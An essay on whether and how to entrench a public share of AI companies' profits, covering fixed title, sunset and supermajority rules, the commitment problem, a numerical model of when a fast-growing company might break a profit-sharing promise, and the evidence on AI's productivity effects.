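People whom an AI company has already wronged have the best case for fixed title, because what the company owes them doesn't depend on what a later majority thinks of them. Even so, the simplest remedy is to pay them in full, soon. A novelist who has received $5,000 in compensation doesn't need a constitutional clause to protect it, and later voters remain free to do anything except take the money back. Fixed title becomes important when the debt is too large to pay at once or depends on future profits. The creditor could then hold shares or a bond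 in her own name.

People who lose their livelihoods need something in between. A 50-year-old translator might give up her trade because the government has promised her ten years of support. She would then depend on that promise as an employee depends on a pension. The government could give her a legal right to all ten years of support and still leave later voters free to close the programme to new applicants.

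Fixing people's fair shares of the total gains in a constitution would often be a mistake. Under the difference principle, the right tax rate is the one that leaves the worst-off group with the most, and nobody can know that rate before seeing how investors respond. Suppose a constitution sets the rate at 40% because economists expect investment to collapse at anything higher. If experience in other countries then shows that 55% would do more for the poor, the constitution would be denying them money it was meant to secure for them. A sufficiency standard is easier to fix in advance, provided the floor rises with prices.

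A guaranteed cheque does little to reduce domination by owners, and entrenching it could create another kind of domination, by one generation over later ones. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) describes the view that a generation can dominate later ones because it has unchecked power over the conditions in which they will live. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that present governments rule over future people, because future people can repeal any law they inherit. His argument is good for ordinary laws, but it becomes weaker the harder a law is to repeal.

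A referendum could partly answer the complaint that nobody asked the public, by showing that today's voters accept AI in return for a permanent dividend. But it couldn't supply the consent of people who grow up later, and if the bargain were irrevocable, they too could complain that nobody asked them.

### Doing nothing also binds

A defender of entrenchment can reply that later voters won't be free in any case. If a legislature does nothing, investors will own the AI companies, and the US Constitution already protects their property. A later majority that wanted some of the shares might have to buy them. A 5 per cent stake would cost $5 billion if the company were worth $100 billion, and $50 billion if it were worth $1 trillion. Serkin notes that a government can bind its successors by waiting while private rights take hold. Posner and Vermeule make the related point that whoever wants to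 change any existing legal arrangement has to assemble a majority.

It is inconsistent to worry that a public dividend binds future voters but not that private title does. Jefferson would probably have agreed. He applied his principle that one generation cannot bind another to hereditary offices, feudal privileges and perpetual monopolies as well as to debts. People who had paid for such privileges, he wrote, had innocently bought something "the seller had no right to convey", so compensating them was a matter of generosity. Few modern courts would treat shareholders that way.

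This reply shows that inaction isn't neutral, but not that a dividend needs special protection. An ordinary tax law would also end the inaction, and voters could revise it later. Investors' protection is also far from complete, since a majority can tax their profits without compensating them. The reply works best as an argument for personal shares, which would give every citizen the same protection that investors already have and no more. Anyone who thinks this is too much security for a citizen's $80,000 would need to explain why a founder's $80 billion should have it.

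### Designs in between

Alaska's scheme guards against the most obvious temptation, spending the principal, and still lets later voters move money between cheques and schools. The principal also needs protection from inflation, because at 3% a year a sum fixed in dollars loses half its purchasing power in about 23 years. The scheme guarantees nothing to any individual, so it suits joint claims better than personal ones. Adding a modest guaranteed payment, such as the $300 in the earlier example, would give each person some security and leave about 70% of the payout for later voters to allocate.

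Jefferson's remedy was a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Posner and Vermeule describe sunset clauses as the mirror image of entrenchment, since both change what happens if a later legislature can't agree. Deadlock preserves an entrenched dividend but ends an expiring one, so a minority that can block renewal can end the dividend. AI companies might find it easy to block renewal of a tax they disliked. Sunset clauses are therefore risky for the payments, but useful for concessions to companies, such as tax breaks or promises of compensation.

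A scheduled review avoids an abrupt end to the scheme. The law could require the legislature to vote every ten years on the rate, the recipients and the uses, with the old terms continuing until it agreed on new ones. Legislators would then have to reconsider a scheme that might otherwise survive through inertia. This wouldn't have satisfied Jefferson, because a faction that liked the old terms could still block new ones.

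Supermajority rules make a law more stable and easier to rely on but frustrate majorities, as Gilbert (2019) observes in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*. If any change to a dividend requires two-thirds of the legislature, slightly more than a third can block an increase as well as a cut. A rule could instead require two-thirds to lower the payment and a simple majority to raise it. That would protect recipients, but legislators could easily raise the payment in a boom and would find it very hard to cut it afterwards. In the United States, either rule would normally have to be in a constitution to bind a later legislature.

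A gentler protection is to make legislators end a payment openly. Posner and Vermeule point to the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets rules for federal agencies. A later law can override the Act only by doing so expressly, so a simple majority can still weaken it, but not by accident or by implication. For an AI dividend, such a clause would have to come with a standing appropriation, so that payments continued until Congress voted to change them. Otherwise, Congress could stop the payments by leaving them out of the budget.

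Voters could also keep the power to cancel a payment but have to give recipients notice. In the earlier example, an annual payment of $1,000 with a 10% chance of cancellation each year was worth $6,000. If cancellation took effect only after five years, the payment would be worth about $9,000, because the first five payments would be certain and each later one would be more likely. A new majority that rejected the policy would have to continue it for at most five years, roughly one parliamentary term. The notice period would have to be in a constitution or a contract, because a legislature could repeal an ordinary law along with the dividend.

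## What changes when the gains are fast and held by few

Five years' notice would give a family time to plan, but an AI company whose profits doubled every year would be making 32 times as much by the end of it. Any scheme that secures some of the money now and leaves other decisions to later voters assumes that those voters will still be able to make the company pay. Their legal right to raise the rate would be of little use unless they had enough time to pass a law and a government strong enough to enforce it against the people who would lose from it.

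### Promises made under threat

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson explain much of the history of democracy as a response to this difficulty. In *Our Argument* (2006), a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, they imagine a country run by a rich elite. Most of the time the citizens can't threaten the elite, but in a depression or after a lost war they may be able to organise a revolution. The elite can give them money now and promise them more in later years, but by then the threat will probably have passed and the elite will have no reason to pay. This is known as the commitment problem. A promise isn't believable if the person making it will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to enforce it.

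Suppose the citizens receive 20 a year if the elite shares nothing and 35 if it shares. A revolution would destroy much of the economy but leave them with 25 a year. They would accept 35 every year instead of revolting. But if they can threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten, they can expect the elite to share in only one year out of ten. They would then average 21.5 a year (0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 20), so they revolt. If they could make the threat every other year, they would average 27.5, and the elite could avoid a revolution without giving up any power.

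When the threat is rare, the elite has to let others decide. If it extends the vote and the new voters choose a payment of 30 a year, citizens get less than the elite promised but can expect the payments to last. In 1839 J. R. Stephens, a British campaigner for voting rights, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question" because he thought it would secure every working man a good coat, a roof and a dinner. Acemoglu and Robinson think he was right to demand the vote rather than the dinner, which would have fed people only that day.

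They distinguish de facto power, which a group has through its ability to use force or cause disruption, from de jure power, which political institutions give it. They argue that democracy turns a temporary advantage in de facto power into a lasting advantage in de jure power.

There is good evidence that fear of revolution helped to spread the vote. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research showing that between 1820 and 1938, European countries tended to extend the vote when signs of revolution increased. The paper calls the welfare state "a commitment technology". Its earliest example is the social insurance that Otto von Bismarck introduced in Germany in the 1880s while banning the socialist party. Bismarck gave workers benefits without giving them much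 power, and the insurance outlasted the ban and the empire. So a benefit can sometimes survive even if the people who grant it keep control.

An AI company that promises to share its future profits is in a similar position to the elite. It makes the promise when it needs staff, customers and the government's goodwill, but the large payments come due later, when it may need all three much less. OpenAI replaced its profit cap before the cap had produced any payments.

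### When a strike stops nothing

Workers have often had de facto power because they could stop production. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that factory owners accept democracy more readily than landowners do, partly because they depend on cooperation in the workplace and lose more from unrest. If AI and robots did the work, their owners would have one less reason to compromise.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes this thought to an extreme, which he presents as a worst case rather than a forecast. In his scenario, strikes do the owners no harm, and governments use AI to watch and suppress protesters. He cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that it helped to prevent more. The owners might eventually stop needing customers too. A family with a car factory could convert it to make robots that grow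 the family's food, cook and clean. The family would pay no wages and sell nothing, so ordinary taxes on income and sales would raise nothing from it.

The family would probably be less self-sufficient than this suggests, because its robots would need chips, metals and spare parts from other companies, and a government could tax those purchases. AI also depends on large data centres that can't move, and a government could cut them off from the electricity grid. Workers could therefore lose the power to stop production while the state kept it.

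However, AI companies might gain something like the power to strike. Carvalho points out that a company whose models do much of a country's work could threaten to withdraw them, and a government might hesitate to punish a company that its hospitals and tax offices relied on. If anyone could build and run good models cheaply, this threat would be much weaker, because customers could switch. But cheap models wouldn't restore workers' power to strike, because employers would still replace them with AI.

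### How long a penalty keeps a promise

A simple hypothetical model shows why speed matters. A company earns $200 billion this year and has promised the public 20% of its profits. If it refuses to pay, the government can impose a sanction, such as a fine or exclusion from the national market, that costs the company $500 billion for each year it refuses. The company cares only about money, so it keeps its promise as long as paying costs less than the sanction.

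The company pays this year because it owes only $40 billion. It will stop once it owes more than $500 billion, which is 20% of $2.5 trillion in profits. If profits double every year, it owes $320 billion in year 3 and breaks the promise in year 4, when it owes $640 billion. If profits grow by 10% a year, it owes $477 billion in year 26 and doesn't pass the limit until year 27, when it owes $524 billion, so the promise lasts almost seven times as long.

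The table shows the first year in which the company refuses to pay.

| Yearly sanction | Profits grow 10% a year | Profits grow 30% a year | Profits double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Year 10 | Year 4 | Year 2 |
| $500 billion | Year 27 | Year 10 | Year 4 |
| $1 trillion | Year 34 | Year 13 | Year 5 |
| $5 trillion | Year 51 | Year 19 | Year 7 |

Raising the sanction from $500 billion to $5 trillion gains the public 24 years when profits grow by 10% a year, but only three years when profits double every year.

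Democratic decisions often take longer than that. Alaska paid its first oil dividend six years after voters approved the fund. The US government sued in 1974 to break up the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, and the break-up took effect in 1984. Britain passed its first major voting reform in 1832 and gave women equal voting rights 96 years later, in 1928. A country that elects a president every four years could hold six elections between the company's promise and the end of its payments if profits grew by 10% a year, but perhaps only one if profits doubled every year.

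Profits couldn't keep doubling for long unless the world economy also grew extraordinarily fast. By year 7 the company would earn $25.6 trillion, more than a fifth of current world output. But in the example it stops paying in year 4, when its profits are below 3% of world output.

The example also shows why legislators shouldn't fix a penalty in dollars. If the government could take 25% of the profits of any company that refused to pay 20%, the company would keep paying however fast it grew. A one-time penalty would deter refusal less than a yearly one. For a company that discounts the future at 5% a year, escaping a payment of $40 billion a year forever is worth $800 billion, so it would immediately accept a one-time fine of $500 billion, even if its profits never grew.

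A proportional penalty works only while the government can collect it. Suppose the government could take 40% of the company's profits at first, but lobbying and the threat to withdraw its AI reduced that percentage by a tenth each year. The government could take 21.3% in year 6 and 19.1% in year 7, so the company would stop paying in year 7, whether its profits were doubling or flat. Faster growth would then matter mainly because it may let the company weaken the government faster.

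Real companies also care about their reputations, and their directors can go to prison, so many would probably obey the law for longer than the model predicts.

### Spreading ownership before power moves

If voters may lose the power to collect, they could try to spread ownership before that happens. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the Windfall Clause requires large payments only after a company has become enormously rich, when it may be able to overturn the contract, find a way around it or ignore it. Their Noema essay, *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, extends the objection to a universal basic income. They fear that voters might not support a large one until the labour market had collapsed, when the people who needed it would have little bargaining power left.

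They also argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes. A government that funded itself from AI revenue and sent cheques to its citizens would depend on them less.

Under the Windfall Clause, a company with profits equal to 10% of gross world product would give away 18.1% of those profits, not about 1.81% as the earlier article calculates. The 1.81% figure is the payment as a share of gross world product. In a world economy of $120 trillion, the company would give away about $2.2 trillion a year. The objection about power still applies, because the company would keep $9.8 trillion.

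Huang and Manning would rather give people the means to earn from AI before it transforms the economy. Their proposals include training, internet access, a basic allowance of computing power, and shares held personally or through a national fund. For instance, a haulage company that wanted approval for self-driving lorries might have to give shares to the drivers it replaced. One precedent they cite is the US GI Bill of 1944, which gave returning soldiers education and loans for homes and businesses. Huang and Manning credit it with helping to create a large middle class.

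The GI Bill's education benefits worked because employers wanted educated workers. If AI did most jobs better than graduates could, training would give people skills that few employers would pay for, while shares and computing power would keep some value. In the extreme future that worries Huang and Manning most, people would therefore have to get most of their share of the gains through ownership. Norway is a better precedent for that case than the GI Bill. Its government asserted its rights over North Sea oil when companies first found it, and now taxes oil profits at 78%.

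Some history counts against the fear that governments will act too late. The Collective Intelligence Project article notes that the United States broke up the Bell System, whose revenue had reached almost 2% of American GDP, and that the British Crown took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. It concludes that governments would probably split up, regulate or even nationalise an AI giant before the Windfall Clause took effect. If so, governments don't lose power as easily as the rest of the argument suggests.

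Spreading ownership early may also provoke the people it is meant to restrain. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) shows that land reform or better education can make democracy more secure. Once poorer people own or earn more, they have less reason to vote for heavy taxes, and the rich have less reason to support a coup. But if the rich see a radical reform coming, they may back a coup before it takes effect, as Acemoglu and Robinson believe happened in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. AI companies have no armies, but a company that expected to lose half its shares could move abroad or spend heavily on the next election. A smaller levy would give the company less reason to resist but would take longer to spread ownership.

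### The case for trusting elections

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib think that such alarm underestimates markets and democracy. They compare it to Karl Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would concentrate wealth until the system broke down. Instead, wages rose far above their level in Marx's time, and democracies built welfare states and broke up Standard Oil, which dominated the early oil industry.

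Goldstein and Salib expect elections to work in much the same way with AI. If most people lost their jobs to AI, no party could win without their votes. This argument draws on selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by whose support they need to stay in office. A dictator may need only a few generals and can buy them off, while an elected leader needs roughly half the voters. Politicians would therefore be tempted to tax or even expropriate a single company that owned all the AI, because doing so would please millions of voters and anger very few.

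This shows why a majority would want to share the gains, but not that the company would comply. Voters have de jure power, and the pessimists are worried about de facto power. The historical cases were also slow. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, 41 years after the company's founding. Profits that grow by 10% a year increase about fiftyfold in that time, while profits that double every year grow by more than that in six years.

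Goldstein and Salib also answer the claim, drawn from research on Gulf oil states, that governments neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. In those states, the government owns the oil, sells it abroad and needs only a few people to extract it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still need the owners to pay. But if a few people owned nearly all the AI, the government would depend on them rather than on the public. Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would spread ownership, which is plausible if it happens early enough and people save some of what they receive.

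Their argument implies that a public wealth fund owning half the AI industry, as the US Senate bill proposes, would put the government closer to the position of a Gulf state than taxing the industry would. Norway shows that a country can own great oil wealth and remain democratic, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. Personal shares largely avoid this danger, because the income goes to citizens first and the government has to tax it.

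Trammell and Ho suggest that the argument about lost strike power "may be too fatalistic", noting that rich countries already support many people who do not work. They offer an explanation that doesn't depend on strikes. If one rich person evades tax, everyone else's taxes fund the courts that pursue him, and the others keep paying because they would be pursued too if they stopped. This cooperation could continue indefinitely, even if most of the people it supported had no work to withhold.

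They admit that the same logic could sustain a world in which rich people simply agreed to donate every year, and they know of nobody who proposes to rely on that. A shock or a new bargain among the rich could end either arrangement. Today's welfare states are also only partial evidence. Most workers expect to grow old and have parents who are already old, so they have their own reasons to vote for pensions. The owners of an AI industry would have no such reason to support everyone else.

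### How fast and how concentrated the gains are

Investment in AI is growing very fast. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power devoted to leading models doubles every six months. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, power and chips between 2025 and 2032. That is about 3.6% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent at the peak of its railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

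Company valuations have risen quickly too. OpenAI's went from $500 billion in October 2025 to $1.25 trillion about 13 months later, although part of the increase is cash from new investors. But valuations can also fall fast. Seven of the largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value in one day in July 2026, according to *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai (Feng, 2026).

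The effect on economic output has been much smaller. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, the total is about 0.6%. These figures leave out any productivity gains from using AI.

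Furman told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour would double in about 28 years at 2.5% and in just over seven at 10%, so his forecast would leave governments much more time.

Other economists have reached similar conclusions about the effects so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds small effects on jobs and productivity and reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for working hours and how intensively firms use their existing resources.

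A more optimistic view, reported in Ma (2026), *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, is that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies started to benefit from earlier investments in AI. New technologies often lower productivity at first, while firms reorganise and learn to use them, and raise it later. Furman also takes this pattern seriously. He told Yicai that perhaps a tenth of companies had worked out how to use AI well, which leaves plenty of room for the rest to catch up. Small effects so far are therefore weak evidence that later effects will be small.

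Ownership is already very concentrated. The richest tenth of American households own about 87% of company shares and mutual funds, and Growiec and colleagues add that ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated. OpenAI is a partial exception, because a charitable foundation owns more than a fifth of it.

The owners could also gain political power well before AI transforms the economy. Timcke (2025) argues in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* that the very rich outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and the media. They can do this with money from shares that have risen in value, even if the companies, such as OpenAI, make no profit. A government that waited for large profits before acting could find that the owners already had this influence.

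### What to claim early, and what a mistake would cost

The evidence shows that ownership of AI companies is concentrated and that their valuations can more than double in about the time a legislature needs to pass a major law. It doesn't show that voters are about to lose the power to tax these companies. Together, these findings favour giving the public some ownership soon, but they aren't a good reason to fix the size of a dividend permanently.

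The cost of acting too early depends on how the public gets its shares. Suppose the government pays $700 billion for 5% of AI companies worth a combined $14 trillion, the value implied by Senator Sanders's estimate for his fund. If the shares then lose half their value, the public loses $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each American. If they instead rise to five times their original value, a government that waited would pay $3.5 trillion for the same stake, $2.8 trillion more.

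If these are the only two outcomes, buying early and waiting cost the same on average when the chance of a fivefold rise is one in nine (1/9 × $2.8 trillion equals 8/9 × $350 billion). Today's share price is fair at those same odds, so the government shouldn't expect to make money by buying early. Insurance is a better reason to buy, because the shares could still pay out if wages collapsed and AI companies became difficult to tax.

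Spreading the purchases over ten years would reduce the loss from an early mistake. The first year's purchase would cost $70 billion, and the public would lose $35 billion if prices then halved. If prices instead rose fivefold, the remaining 4.5% would cost $3.15 trillion. Receiving the shares through a tax or a donation would avoid the risk of overpaying, though a large tax of this kind could reduce investment. Whatever the method, the public would be safer holding shares in chipmakers and data centres as well as AI developers, since nobody knows which of them will earn the most.

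A public share that is too large is easier to correct than one that is too small, because the companies and their investors have the money and lawyers to press for a reduction, while the people who lose from too small a share may be unemployed and have little influence. This is a reason to lean towards a larger claim, as long as later voters can reduce it. A promise to compensate AI companies for future safety rules would be harder to undo, because some of the world's richest organisations would have a strong incentive to enforce it.

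Goldstein and Salib argue that the power to reverse bad policies becomes more valuable as the future becomes less certain and mistakes become harder to undo. That is a reason to protect later voters' ability to act on what they learn, rather than entrench a particular tax rate or payment now, when economists can't agree whether AI has raised productivity at all. Those voters would need the right to inspect the companies' accounts, penalties that grow with profits, and enough publicly or personally owned shares to keep providing some income even if a company became too powerful to tax.
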